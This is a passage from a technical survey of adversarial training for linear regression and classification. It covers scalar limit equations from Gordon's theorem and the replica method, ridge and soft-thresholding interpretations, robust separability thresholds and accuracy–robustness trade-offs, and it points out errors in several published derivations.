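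If k is at most √(2/π), there is no positive solution. The second term of E then vanishes, and the trained vector is zero in the limit. Collecting everything gives the scalar problem of Javanmard and colleagues:

max over β, γ, τ_h, min over a, τ_g, of E + βτ_g/2 − a(β² + γ²)/(2τ_h) − aτ_h/2 + γ√(ρ + a²β²/τ_h²).

The derivation exchanges minima and maxima in the auxiliary problem, a step that needs more care than this outline gives it because that problem is not convex-concave. Javanmard and colleagues justify the exchange asymptotically through the primary problem, which is convex-concave. The final function is jointly convex in a and τ_g and concave in the other three variables, so a simple gradient method finds the solution. They prove that the solution is unique whenever ε > 0, and also for ε = 0 if α > 1.

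### What the scalars mean

| Scalar | Meaning at the solution |
|---|---|
| a | length of the error (w − w*)/√d |
| β | size of the loss gradients: β² is α times their mean square over the training examples |
| γ | rate at which the training loss rises with √q |
| τ_h | sets the noise in the weights, whose standard deviation before shrinking is aβ/τ_h |
| τ_g | sets V = τ_g/β, which measures how far one example can move its own residual |

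Since Vε√q = τs, the cut-off determines the length of the trained vector, √q = τs/(εV). Together with a, this length determines both errors. At ε = 0, a takes its least-squares value.

Setting the derivatives to zero also gives a simple picture of the trained vector. It behaves like c(w* + νh), with ν = aβ/τ_h. Each weight is the true weight plus Gaussian noise, multiplied by a common shrinkage factor c. The shrinkage comes from γ, because a ridge penalty Λq/2 would pull on the length of w with force Λ√q. The attack therefore acts like ridge regression with

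Λ = γ/√q = αε² + αεM/√q.

The match with ridge regression is only approximate, because the attack also adds a multiple of |r| to the loss on each residual r. The kink in |r| at zero makes training fit a share F(τ) of the examples perfectly.

### Trained models with finite data

The table compares training without an attack to training with ε = 0.5, for ρ = σ = 1 and a test budget of 0.5. Its entries come from solving the scalar problem. At α = 0.5, "no attack" means the limit as ε goes to zero, which is the shortest vector that fits the data perfectly.

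| α | Standard error, no attack | Standard error, ε = 0.5 | Robust error, no attack | Robust error, ε = 0.5 | Λ at ε = 0.5 | Zero residuals at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 4.42 | 4.20 | 0.13 | 87% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 2.31 | 1.3 | 8% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.28 | 1.84 | 9.8 | 1% |
| ∞ | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.05 | 1.76 | ∞ | 0% |

Adversarial training lowers the standard error in the first two rows and raises it in the last two. The difference comes from the ridge penalty that the attack implies, shown in the Λ column. The penalty that minimises the standard error is σ²/ρ, which is 1 here, for every α. The implied penalty is far too weak at α = 0.5, about right at α = 2 and ten times too strong at α = 10.

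The possible improvement over least squares also shrinks as data accumulate. For a Gaussian teacher, the lowest standard error any estimator can reach is 1 + (√(α² + 4) − α)/2. This is 1.41 at α = 2, compared with 2 for least squares, and 1.099 at α = 10, compared with 1.111 for least squares. But too much shrinkage can raise the error up to 2, the error of the zero vector.

A very small budget still helps at every finite α above 1. Javanmard and colleagues show that for small ε the standard error is

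ασ²/(α − 1) − 2√(2/π)·σ³α^(3/2)·ε / ((α − 1)²·√(σ² + ρ(α − 1))),

up to terms of order ε². (The last line of their proof loses the factor 2, which the proposition itself has.) For ρ = σ = 1 the slope is −3.2 at α = 2 but only −0.2 at α = 10, and it diverges as α approaches 1. At α = 10 they put the start of the harmful range at about ε = 0.15.

For a fixed test budget, varying the training budget ε traces out a curve of standard and robust errors. As α grows, this curve approaches the best possible trade-off. With unlimited data, the training objective is the robust error at budget ε, and its minimiser is a shrunken copy of w*. Raising ε from zero to the test budget moves c from 1 to 0.517 in the example, which covers the whole optimal curve. Javanmard and colleagues prove this limit. Their explicit formula for the ε that matches a given λ is wrong because the derivation drops a factor of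 ½. At λ = 0, the formula should give the test budget but does not. The theorem still holds because a matching ε exists for every λ.

Their simulations of the trade-off used d = 1000, ρ = σ = 1 and a test budget of 0.5. They minimised the training objective by gradient descent for a range of ε and computed the two errors of each fitted vector from the closed forms, which avoided noise from a finite test set. The results lie close to the predicted curves. For the plots of standard error against ε and against d/n, they drew the entries of w* from a standard Gaussian and averaged over 100 draws of features and noise.

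### Double descent under attack

Without an attack, the standard error of least squares goes to infinity as the number of features approaches the number of examples, then falls as more features are added. This fall is the second half of double descent. For ρ = σ = 1, the error is α/(α − 1) above α = 1 and 2 + α²/(1 − α) below it. The second descent therefore falls toward 2, the error of the zero vector, as α goes to 0, and the lowest errors all occur with more examples than features.

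Javanmard and colleagues find that the peak persists under adversarial training. It stays near d/n = 1 for small ε and shifts to larger d/n as ε grows. At ε = 0.5, the scalar problem gives a finite peak, with a standard error of about 2.5 at d/n of about 1.7. At d/n = 1, where the error of least squares diverges, the standard error is 1.9.

They loosely describe this as a shift of the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model starts to fit its training data perfectly. At any fixed ε > 0, the cut-off τ is finite, so some training residuals stay non-zero however many features there are per example. At the peak for ε = 0.5, about 70% of the examples have zero residual. The penalty Λ is weak there because M, the average residual, is small, and the model fits much of the label noise.

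### When training returns the minimum-norm interpolator

On a finite data set, adversarial training with a positive budget can fit every example perfectly. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that small budgets give the minimum-norm interpolator, the vector of smallest dual norm that fits the data. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, found the exact threshold. Their result holds for any attack norm and any data matrix X with n < d linearly independent rows, where the score is the unscaled w·x.

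Let âᵢ be the rate at which the smallest possible dual norm changes with the label yᵢ. These numbers solve a convex problem: maximise â·y subject to ‖Xᵀâ‖ ≤ 1 in the attack norm. Adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator if and only if

0 < ε ≤ 1/(n·maxᵢ|âᵢ|).

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the model no longer fits example i perfectly and leaves a small residual r. The loss is the average of (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖⋆)², so the residual raises it by 2ε‖w‖⋆|r|/n. The residual also allows the norm of w to fall by |âᵢr|, which lowers the loss by 2ε²‖w‖⋆|âᵢr|. The decrease exceeds the increase only if ε|âᵢ| > 1/n, so interpolation is optimal as long as no example satisfies this inequality.

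Ridge regression, by contrast, reaches the minimum-norm interpolator only in the limit of zero penalty. A single training example, with y = 1 and an input x of length 1, shows the difference. For w = cx with c between 0 and 1, the worst-case residual is 1 − c + εc. This is smallest at c = 1 for every ε below 1 and at c = 0 for every ε above 1, so the solution jumps at ε = 1. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 Gaussian features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold under adversarial training but decline gradually under ridge regression.

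The threshold is compatible with the proportional limit. For Gaussian features and labels under a Euclidean attack, the vector â points in a uniformly random direction, so its largest entry exceeds the typical one by a factor of about √(2 log n). The threshold therefore goes to zero as n grows with α fixed, which is why the scalar problem never predicts complete interpolation at positive ε. But this factor less than doubles between n = 60 and n = 1,000,000, so the threshold falls very slowly and a simulation of any practical size can show it clearly.

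At the other extreme, Ribeiro and colleagues show that the trained vector is exactly zero if and only if ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute labels. In the Gaussian model this bound tends to

√(π/2)·√(ρ/(ρ + σ²) + 1/α).

For ρ = σ = 1, the smallest attack strength at which adversarial training gives a zero vector is 1.98 at α = 0.5 and 0.97 at α = 10. Ridge regression does not give a zero vector at any finite penalty.

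Both thresholds stay the same if all labels are multiplied by a constant. This is useful under maximum-coordinate attacks, where adversarial training resembles the Lasso (least squares with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights). The standard guarantee for the Lasso needs a penalty proportional to the noise level, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable bound on prediction error for a budget of order √(log d/n), which can be set without knowing the noise level. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights as the penalty or budget varied.

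Interpolation does not guarantee robustness, which also depends on the norm of the attack. In their Gaussian experiment with n = 60, the threshold rose with the number of features, which suggests a more robust interpolator. But if the training attack is Euclidean and the test attack can change every coordinate, their bound on the gap between robust and standard error grows as √d. They also observed that the best training budget does not always equal the test budget.

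### Other attack norms and correlated features

The exact results above assume uncorrelated features. Javanmard and colleagues remark that their analysis extends to correlated features but omit the derivation. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, allow any attack norm and any covariance Σₓ, but their results hold only up to constant factors. The paper appeared at ICML 2024 as *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*.

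With the score written as w·x, ‖w‖⋆ takes the place of √q in the robust error. The middle term of that formula is awkward, but it lies between zero and √(2/π) times the sum of the other two. Dropping it changes the robust error by a factor of at most 1.8. What remains is easy to minimise:

(w − w*)ᵀΣₓ(w − w*) + ε²‖w‖⋆².

The minimiser, which uses an explicit penalty of ε², therefore has a robust error within a factor of 1.8 of the best possible. In the worked example it is w*/(1 + ε²), so c is 0.8, compared with 0.517 for the exact solution. Despite this much weaker shrinkage, its robust error is 1.85, only 5% above the optimum of 1.76.

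The approximation shows when accuracy and robustness conflict by more than a constant factor. Dohmatob and Scetbon study Euclidean attacks on features whose k-th largest variance falls as a power of k, faster than 1/k. The squared component of w* in the k-th direction falls as k^(−η). If η > 1, the length of w* stays bounded as d grows, and w* is robust up to a constant. If η ≤ 1, the length grows without bound because w* has many components that hardly affect the predictions but that an attacker can exploit. Other vectors still have a small robust error, but they are less accurate than w*.

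A similar conflict arises for uncorrelated features when the attack can change every coordinate and the k-th entry of w* is 1/k. The entries sum to about log d, so a budget of order 1/log d is enough to shift the prediction of w* by an amount of order one. With vanishing label noise, the best robust error still goes to zero. Keeping only the large entries of w* achieves this, because the many small entries contribute most of the sum but little of the accuracy.

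Dohmatob and Scetbon abandon Gordon's theorem because, they argue, it yields no analytic results beyond Euclidean attacks on uncorrelated features. Their objection concerns explicit formulas, since the theorem can still produce scalar equations for other norms. Their analysis covers all vectors w, so it does not predict which one will result from training on a finite dataset.

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) show in *Robust Linear Regression: Gradient-descent, Early-stopping, and Beyond* that ordinary gradient descent, stopped early, is optimally robust to Euclidean attacks up to a constant factor. It can be arbitrarily far from optimal against matrix-weighted attacks, for which they propose transforming the data to suit the attack before running gradient descent.

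## Binary classification under attacks on every coordinate

A classifier uses only the sign of the score, so the length of w, which was central in regression, has no effect on its errors. Adversarial training can change the errors only by changing the direction of w. An attack on every coordinate penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which makes the change in direction more complicated than it is under a Euclidean attack.

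Taheri and colleagues applied the CGMT to this problem in 2020, as did Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2022). Taheri and colleagues cover the teacher model and the Gaussian mixture model, with a ridge penalty. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi cover only the mixture model and use no regulariser, but they also analyse training sets that a linear classifier can fit perfectly.

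### The Gaussian mixture model

In the mixture model, the features of an example with label y are

x = y·w*/√d + standard Gaussian noise.

The two classes are round clouds centred at w*/√d and −w*/√d, each at distance √ρ from the origin. The margin of a fresh input is m + √q·ξ, where ξ is a standard Gaussian, and an attack lowers it by εP^(1/p*). Therefore

robust error = Φ( −(m − εP^(1/p*))/√q ).

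Without an attack this is Φ(−c√ρ), where c = m/√(ρq) is the cosine of the angle between w and w*.

In the teacher model without label noise, the margin is instead (m/√ρ)|s| + ηξ, where s is the standardised teacher score and η = ‖w⊥‖/√d, as before. A classifier along w* labels every clean input correctly, but many inputs lie so close to its boundary that even a weak attack changes their predicted labels. In the mixture model, a classifier along w* misclassifies a fraction Φ(−√ρ) of clean inputs, which is 16% at ρ = 1. The distance between the classes also sets a natural scale for the attack budget, because a Euclidean attacker with ε = √ρ can move both class centres to the origin, and then no classifier does better than guessing.

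### Eight scalars

The derivation follows the same steps as in regression, with two changes. First, a general loss g enters the result through its Moreau envelope because, unlike the squared loss, it need not have an explicit proximal operator. Second, under a maximum-coordinate attack, m and q no longer determine the amount t by which the attack lowers the margin, so t and its multiplier γ remain in the final problem.

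Take independent features of unit variance, ρ = 1 and a ridge penalty λq added to the average loss. Let env_g(ω; V) be the Moreau envelope of g, T a random entry of w*, and h an independent standard Gaussian. The problem of Taheri and colleagues is then to minimise over η, m, t and τ_g, and maximise over β, γ, m̂ and τ_h,

E[ env_g(Z − t; τ_g/β) ] + βτ_g/2 − γt + m̂m + (λ − τ_h/(2η))·(η² + m²)
+ E[ min over ω of εγ|ω| + τ_hω²/(2η) − ω(m̂T + βh/√α) ].

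Here Z is the margin of a fresh input before the attack: m + √(η² + m²)·ξ in the mixture model and m|s| + ηξ in the noiseless teacher model. (Taheri and colleagues write the last expectation as a Moreau envelope of the absolute value; expanding its square gives this shorter form.)

| Scalar | Role at the solution |
|---|---|
| m | overlap of w with w* |
| η | length of the part of w perpendicular to w*, divided by √d |
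| t | amount by which the attack lowers every margin, equal to ε times the average absolute weight |
| τ_g | sets V = τ_g/β, which measures how far one example can move its own margin |
| β | root-mean-square slope of the loss over the training examples |
| γ | average size of that slope, and so the rate at which the training loss rises with t |
| m̂ | strength of the pull of the data towards w* |
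| τ_h | sets τ_h/η, the curvature of the training objective in a single weight |

If the test budget is ε_test, the robust error converges to

Φ( −(m − tε_test/ε)/√(η² + m²) )

in the mixture model, and to the probability that m|s| + ηξ is below tε_test/ε in the noiseless teacher model. Uncorrelated features with unequal variances need no further scalars. For a Euclidean attack on features of equal variance, t is simply ε√q, and four scalars are enough.

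### Soft thresholding

The inner minimisation over ω describes a single trained weight. Its solution uses the proximal operator of the absolute value, called soft thresholding:

soft(x; a) = sign(x)·max(|x| − a, 0).

The weight is (η/τ_h)·soft(m̂T + βh/√α; εγ), so a maximum-coordinate attack makes a share of the weights exactly zero.

In the mixture model, setting the derivatives to zero also gives m̂ = γ. Each weight is then a common constant times

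soft(T + νh; ε), with ν = β/(γ√α).

Adversarial training thus acts like adding noise of standard deviation ν to each entry of w* and then soft-thresholding the result at the attack budget. Under a Euclidean attack, the same formula holds without the thresholding.

A simple benchmark for the noise level is the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ over the training set, which estimates the entries of w* with noise 1/√α. The ratio β/γ of the root-mean-square slope to the average slope is at least 1, with equality only if all examples have the same slope. A trained classifier is therefore at least as noisy as this average, and noisier the more its fit depends on a few difficult examples.

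### The best possible robust error

The natural benchmark is the Bayes robust error, the lowest robust error of any classifier, including one that knows w*. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, use a 2019 theorem of Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal to give a simple formula for it. Let μ = w*/√d be the centre of the positive class. For any fixed z within the budget, an attacker can add −yz to every input, which moves the centres of the mixture to ±(μ − z). No classifier has an error below Φ(−‖μ − z‖) on that mixture. The attacker's best choice is the z that minimises ‖μ − z‖, and for that z the linear classifier with weights μ − z has a robust error of exactly Φ(−‖μ − z‖).

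For a Euclidean attack, the best z points along μ, so the optimal classifier still points along w* and the Bayes robust error is Φ(−(√ρ − ε)) for ε up to √ρ. For a maximum-coordinate attack with rescaled budget ε, subtracting the best z soft-thresholds every entry of w* at ε. If these entries are standard Gaussian and ε = 0.5, the optimal classifier gives zero weight to 38% of the features. Its robust error is lower than that of w* (0.259 instead of 0.274) but its standard error is higher (0.170 instead of 0.159), so accuracy and robustness conflict mildly here.

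The shape of w* matters more than its length under this attack. Dan and colleagues compare two mixtures, each with centres at distance 6 from the origin, under a rescaled budget of 6. If all the entries of μ are equal, the attacker can cancel them all, and the Bayes robust error is 1/2. If a single entry is 6 and the others are zero, the attacker can lower that entry by only 6/√d, and the error tends to Φ(−6), about one in a billion, as d grows.

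Does adversarial training reach this limit as data accumulate? Taheri and colleagues prove that it does for Euclidean attacks, the exponential loss, no ridge penalty and ρ = 1, whenever the training and test budgets are both below 1. With unlimited data, the expected loss under attack is

exp( ε√q − m + q/2 ),

and its minimiser is (1 − ε)w*. The training budget changes only the length of this vector, so any budget below 1 gives the optimal classifier. The same calculation for a maximum-coordinate attack gives soft(w*; ε). This is the optimal classifier when the training budget equals the test budget, but in general not otherwise.

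At any finite α, a gap remains. Dan and colleagues measure the difficulty of a mixture by r = 2‖μ − z‖. They show that, in the worst case over mixtures with the same r, the smallest achievable excess over the Bayes robust error is of order d/n and shrinks roughly as exp(−r²/8) as r grows.

### Robust separability

A training set is robustly separable if some w classifies every example correctly even after the worst attack on it, that is, if

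yᵢw·xᵢ/√d > ε‖w‖⋆/d^(1/p*) for every i.

Dividing by the right-hand side shows that this condition is ordinary linear separability with a limit on the dual norm. Some w with rescaled dual norm at most 1/ε must give every example a margin above 1.

Taheri and colleagues conjectured that there is a sharp threshold α*, below which the data are robustly separable with high probability and above which they are not. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi proved it for the mixture model. For a Euclidean attack, their formula is equivalent to

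α* = max over c of (1 − c²) / E[ (ξ + ε − c√ρ)₊² ],

where the subscript + again replaces negative values by zero.

The two parts of this ratio come from the auxiliary problem in Gordon's theorem. For a w with q = 1 and alignment c with w*, an attacked margin in that problem falls short of zero by (ξ + ε − c√ρ)₊, and the squared shortfalls of n examples add up to about n times the expectation in the denominator. The part of w perpendicular to w* can adapt to the training data and offset a total squared shortfall of at most d(1 − c²). Separation is possible if the total squared shortfall is below this limit for some c.

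At ρ = 1 the threshold is 3.70 without an attack, 1.51 at ε = 0.5 and 0.72 at ε = 1. A stronger attacker always lowers it, and moving the classes apart at a fixed budget raises it. For other norms, the free part of w must also keep the dual norm small, which leaves it less room to adapt. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi measure this room by a spherical width, the average over random unit vectors of the largest projection that any vector in a given set has on them. (Their general theorem prints a minimum where the formula needs a maximum, which their own examples use.)

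Training without a regulariser behaves differently on the two sides of the threshold. Above it, the minimiser is bounded, and its errors converge to the values that the scalar problem predicts. Below it, as with ordinary separable data, the logistic and exponential losses have no minimiser. The direction of w still converges under gradient descent. Its limit is the robust max-margin classifier, which minimises ‖w‖ subject to

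yᵢw·xᵢ/√d − ε‖w‖⋆/d^(1/p*) ≥ 1 for every i.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi include the hinge loss in this result, but its gradient is zero once every attacked margin exceeds 1, so gradient descent can stop at a separating vector other than the max-margin classifier. Adding a very small ridge penalty does select the max-margin classifier.

For any data set, the robust max-margin direction under a Euclidean attack does not depend on ε. The attack subtracts the same multiple of ‖w‖ from every margin, so the direction that maximizes the smallest margin stays the same. Below the threshold, Euclidean adversarial training therefore returns the same classifier as ordinary training, up to the length of w.

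### How the errors change with data and budget

In their main experiments, Taheri and colleagues used the hinge loss and the mixture model with d = 200, standard Gaussian entries of √d·μ and a ridge penalty of 10⁻⁴. They fitted w by gradient descent under maximum-coordinate attacks and measured errors on 3,000 test points in each of the 20 runs. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi used d = 400 and 100 runs, and their simulations also match the theory closely.

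The standard and robust errors both fall steadily as α grows. Taheri and colleagues observe a second sharp drop just above the robust separability threshold, and the robust error approaches the Bayes robust error with more data. Neither paper finds the double descent that occurs in regression. Taheri and colleagues attribute its absence to decreasing losses such as the hinge loss. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note that others have observed double descent in classification without an attacker when the model is given only some of the relevant features.

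The effect of the training budget ε on standard accuracy depends on the attack norm. Under Euclidean attacks, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that standard accuracy stays flat as ε grows until the data are no longer robustly separable, and then rises. The noise level ν accounts for this rise. A larger ε lowers every attacked margin, so the loss has a similar slope at more examples, and the trained vector moves closer to the plain average of the yᵢxᵢ.

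Because a convex loss lies above its tangent at zero, the trained vector w is zero once ε exceeds the length of the average, which tends to √(ρ + 1/α). When ε is just below this length, w must point almost exactly along the average. For α = 2 and ρ = 1, the formulas give the following errors.

| Classifier | Training budget | Alignment c | Standard error | Robust error at test budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
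| Max-margin | 0 to 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.282 | 0.469 |
| Average of yᵢxᵢ | approaching 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.207 | 0.376 |
| w* itself | none | 1 | 0.159 | 0.309 |

The max-margin classifier is only as accurate as a plain average over a quarter of the examples. Without knowing the direction of w* in advance, one can do no better than the plain average in this model, so strong Euclidean adversarial training is close to optimal. Both errors depend on c alone, so the same training budget minimizes both. Consistent with this, Taheri and colleagues found that raising the Euclidean training budget always lowered both errors in their mixture experiments. This benefit comes from the mixture model's round clouds, for which averaging is ideal, rather than from a general link between accuracy and robustness.

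The results are less favourable under maximum-coordinate attacks. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that adversarial training hurts standard accuracy in the robustly separable regime. Beyond the separability threshold, standard accuracy first improves and then falls as the budget grows, and the turning point depends on α. This pattern can arise because more even slopes reduce the noise in the weights, while thresholding discards features that carry some information.

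In the experiments of Taheri and colleagues, the best training budget for robustness is also typically larger than the test budget, and it declines as α grows. Soft thresholding helps explain this. For Gaussian entries T and a given noise level ν, the threshold that minimises the robust error is ε_test(1 + ν²), because noisy estimates need more shrinkage than exact ones. This is only a guide, since ν itself changes with the training budget, but it correctly puts the best training budget above the test budget. It also gives the correct limit, since ν vanishes as α goes to infinity and the two budgets become equal.

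In the teacher model with noiseless labels, more data again lowered both errors, but at a fixed α adversarial training barely improved the robust error.

### When adversarial training raises the robust error

With little data and an attacker who can change only one feature, adversarial training can be worse than ordinary training even on attacked inputs. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang prove this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) for linear classification of data whose first feature equals the label y times a positive constant R. The other d − 1 features are noise, here with unit variance. The attacker can change the first feature by up to ε < R, so an attack never changes the true label. A classifier that uses only the first feature makes no errors, with or without an attack.

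The training set has fewer than d − 1 examples, so the noise features are enough to separate it. Let K be the largest margin that a unit vector of weights on the noise features can achieve. A classifier of length 1 with weight a on the signal and a weight vector of length b on the noise has a smallest attacked margin of at most a(R − ε) + bK. This is largest when

a : b = (R − ε) : K.

Raising the training budget shrinks the apparent value of the signal and moves weight onto the noise. On a fresh input the noise features contribute a Gaussian of standard deviation b, and the robust error is

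Φ( −(R − ε)(R − ε_test)/K ),

which increases with ε for every test budget below R.

In one simulation by Clarysse and colleagues, with d = 1000, n = 50, R = 6 and K about 4.4, the robust error at a test budget of 4.5 was 2% after ordinary training and 30% after adversarial training with the same budget. The gap widens as d/n grows, then narrows because ordinary training also fails to learn the signal when there are too few examples.

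This result is consistent with the Euclidean one because the attacks differ. When the attacker can change only the signal, the margin falls by ε|w₁|, which penalises the one useful weight but not the useless ones. A Euclidean attack on the same data would leave the max-margin direction unchanged at every budget for which the data remain robustly separable, so the harm would disappear. Clarysse and colleagues extend their theorem to small ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. The strongest such attack changes only the feature with the largest weight.

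Small samples are also essential. In the proportional limit, pure noise can separate the labels only when n is below about 2d. With more examples, K is negative, the best b is zero, and training with any budget below R finds the perfect classifier. The signal in this model is noiseless, whereas in the Gaussian mixture noise affects every direction and the Bayes robust error is positive.

Clarysse and colleagues observed the same dependence on sample size in image classifiers, using attacks that obscure the object. On pictures of water birds and land birds, they let the attacker darken or brighten the bird. Adversarial training increased the robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and reduced it with more. When the attack was motion blur, the robust error rose with 20 images and fell with 50. Where adversarial training increased the robust error, it made the networks slightly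 less likely to change their predictions under attack but raised the standard error by more. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with black 2 × 2 masks as the attack, searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training increased the robust error. Early stopping did not remove the harm from adversarial training.

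## The replica calculation and the eight self-consistent equations

Physicists derive the same limiting errors with the replica method, which they developed to study disordered materials such as spin glasses. The method is quick but is not a proof. It gives a compact system of equations that recent papers on adversarial classification use in place of Gordon's scalars.

The setting here is the simplest one for classification: independent standard Gaussian features, a Euclidean attack and noiseless labels, yᵢ = sign(w*·xᵢ). The trained vector minimises

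H(w) = Σᵢ g( yᵢw·xᵢ/√d − ε√P ) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where P = ‖w‖²/d.

H sums the losses instead of averaging them, which only changes the scale of λ.

### A distribution that concentrates on the minimiser

The replica calculation treats w as a random variable with a Gibbs distribution, whose probability density is proportional to exp(−B·H(w)), where B is the inverse temperature. Physicists write β for the inverse temperature, but here β already stands for one of Gordon's scalars. If H were (w − 3)²/2 for a single weight w, the distribution would be Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1/B. As B tends to infinity, the temperature falls to zero and the distribution concentrates on the minimiser of H.

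As B grows, −(log Z)/B tends to the minimum value of H, where Z = ∫ exp(−B·H(w)) dw is the normalising constant. Since (log Z)/d is nearly the same for every typical training set, computing the average of log Z over random data is enough.

Averaging a logarithm is hard, but averaging a power is often easy, and the replica identity connects the two:

E[log Z] = lim as r → 0 of (1/r) log E[Z^r].

The identity holds because Z^r is approximately 1 + r log Z when r is small. For example, suppose Z equals 1 or e² with equal probability, so that log Z averages 1. The right-hand side is 1.43 at r = 1, 1.05 at r = 0.1 and 1.005 at r = 0.01. The value at r = 1 is the logarithm of the plain average of Z, which exceeds the true value of 1 because the larger value of Z dominates that average.

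### The average over the data

When r is a whole number, Z^r is an integral over r vectors w¹, …, wʳ, called replicas, which all face the same training set. Now take a single training input x. The teacher's score w*·x/√d and the r replica scores wᵃ·x/√d are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are

- ρ for the teacher's score with itself;
- mₐ = wᵃ·w*/d for the teacher's score with that of replica a;
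- Q_ab = wᵃ·wᵇ/d for the scores of replicas a and b.

The average of exp(−B × loss) over this input therefore depends on the replicas only through these overlaps and the sizes Pₐ = ‖wᵃ‖²/d. The n examples are independent, so the average over the training set is the n-th power of the average over one example. The training-set average is exponential in d because n = αd.

The volume of replica vectors with given overlaps is also exponential in d. To compute it, one introduces a conjugate variable for each overlap, which acts as a Lagrange multiplier. Conjugates carry a hat: m̂, for example, belongs to m. The result is an integral of the form

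E[Z^r] = ∫ exp( d·Φ_r(overlaps, conjugates) ),

and for large d the stationary point of Φ_r, called the saddle point, dominates it. The data have disappeared, but the number of overlaps still depends on r.

### Replica symmetry

The overlap matrix Q_ab has r(r + 1)/2 distinct entries, and the limit r → 0 still has to be taken. The usual approach is to assume replica symmetry, which means that all replicas are statistically identical. Then every mₐ equals m, every Pₐ equals P, the diagonal entries of the overlap matrix equal Q, and the off-diagonal entries equal q.

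Under this assumption, each replica's score is the sum of a Gaussian part of variance q, which all replicas share, and a private part of variance Q − q. As B grows, the replicas all converge to the same minimiser, so the private variance vanishes as Q − q = V/B, where V stays finite.

This is how the Moreau envelope enters. Let ω be the shared part of the score, multiplied by the label. Integrating over the private part gives

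∫ exp( −B[ (x − ω)²/(2V) + g(x − ε√P) ] ) dx,

up to a constant factor. For large B, only the smallest value of the square bracket matters, and this is the Moreau envelope of g at ω − ε√P. The V of the replica method is thus the same V that measured how far one example can move its own score.

On the side of the weights, the remaining coupling between replicas is q̂ times the sum of wᵃ·wᵇ over all pairs. A standard Gaussian identity replaces this coupling with a random vector h, common to all replicas, whose d entries are independent standard Gaussians. Each replica then minimises

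½(λ + V̂ + P̂)‖w‖² − w·(m̂w* + √q̂·h)

on its own. In the limit, the trained weights behave like the minimiser (m̂w* + √q̂·h)/(λ + V̂ + P̂), a noisy and shrunken copy of the teacher.

### The scalar potential

Letting r go to 0 and then B to infinity turns the exponent into a function of eight scalars:

F = m·m̂ + ½Vq̂ − ½qV̂ − ½PP̂ + α·E[ env_g(ω − ε√P; V) ] − (ρm̂² + q̂)/(2(λ + V̂ + P̂)).

As before, ω = (m/√ρ)|s| + ηξ is the margin of a fresh input, where η² = q − m²/ρ and s and ξ are independent standard Gaussians. The value of F at its stationary point is the limit of min H/d.

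The derivatives are easiest to write in terms of the slope of the loss after training. Let x be the proximal point of g at ω − ε√P, which is the attacked margin that the example reaches once the model has trained on it, and define

G(ω) = −g′(x) = (x − ω + ε√P)/V.

G is never negative, because g never increases. The envelope changes at rate −G when its position moves and at rate −G²/2 when V grows. Setting the derivatives of F to zero gives the eight self-consistent equations. Four come from the loss:

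- m̂ = α√(2/(πρ))·E[G(ηξ)]
- q̂ = α·E[G(ω)²]
- V̂ = −α·E[G′(ω)]
- P̂ = (αε/√P)·E[G(ω)]

The other four come from the weights:

- V = 1/(λ + V̂ + P̂)
- m = ρm̂V
- q = (ρm̂² + q̂)V²
- P = (ρm̂² + q̂)V²

The average in the equation for m̂ is over ηξ instead of ω because the labels depend on the teacher's score only through its sign. The labels change sign where that score is zero, and there the fresh margin has no component from the teacher. With label noise of standard deviation τ, ρ becomes ρ + τ² in this equation and in the distribution of ω, but not in the equations for the weights.

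For isotropic features, P equals q, so one equation is redundant. The two differ for other attack norms and correlated features, so it is useful to keep them separate. Tanner and colleagues point out that many analyses of convex estimation split the equations into those for the loss and those for the regulariser, and the attack adds P and P̂ without changing that split.

### What the attack adds

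The attack shifts the loss by ε√P and also adds P̂ to the ridge penalty λ. The equations give the size of P̂.

Neither effect depends on high dimension. On any data set, let Gᵢ be −g′ at the attacked margin of example i. If g is differentiable and w is not zero, setting the gradient of H to zero gives

(λ + P̂)w = (1/√d) Σᵢ Gᵢyᵢxᵢ, with P̂ = (ε/√P)·(1/d) Σᵢ Gᵢ.

The term with P̂ is the gradient of the attack's shift, which points along w. Since (1/d) Σᵢ Gᵢ is α times the average slope, the formula for P̂ is the fourth loss equation before any limit is taken. The trained vector therefore also solves a training problem without an attacker, in which the loss has a fixed shift ε√P and the ridge penalty is λ + P̂. The penalty Λ = αε² + αεM/√q in linear regression is another instance of this formula, because half the squared worst-case loss has average slope M + ε√q.

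Tuning λ can compensate for the extra ridge penalty, at least as long as the best λ stays positive, but it can't compensate for the shift. Tanner and colleagues tested this for isotropic features by choosing, for each training budget, the λ that minimises the standard error. The error still depended on the budget, so adversarial training does more than a well-chosen ridge penalty would.

The stationarity condition also serves to check the published equations, which disagree with one another:

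- Tanner and colleagues print the factor in P̂ as −ε/(2√P) in their main theorem and ε/(2√P) in their appendices. The minus sign would make the penalty negative. The factor ½ suits a penalty written as P̂‖w‖², which is how their algorithm uses it, but their denominators λ + V̂ + P̂ belong to a penalty of (P̂/2)‖w‖², for which the factor is ε/√P.
- The 2024 preprint of Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues has 2ε/√P for matrix-weighted attacks, twice the correct value. For ℓp attacks it multiplies by p* where it should divide by p*, and its equation for q averages the proximal operator of the regulariser instead of its square.
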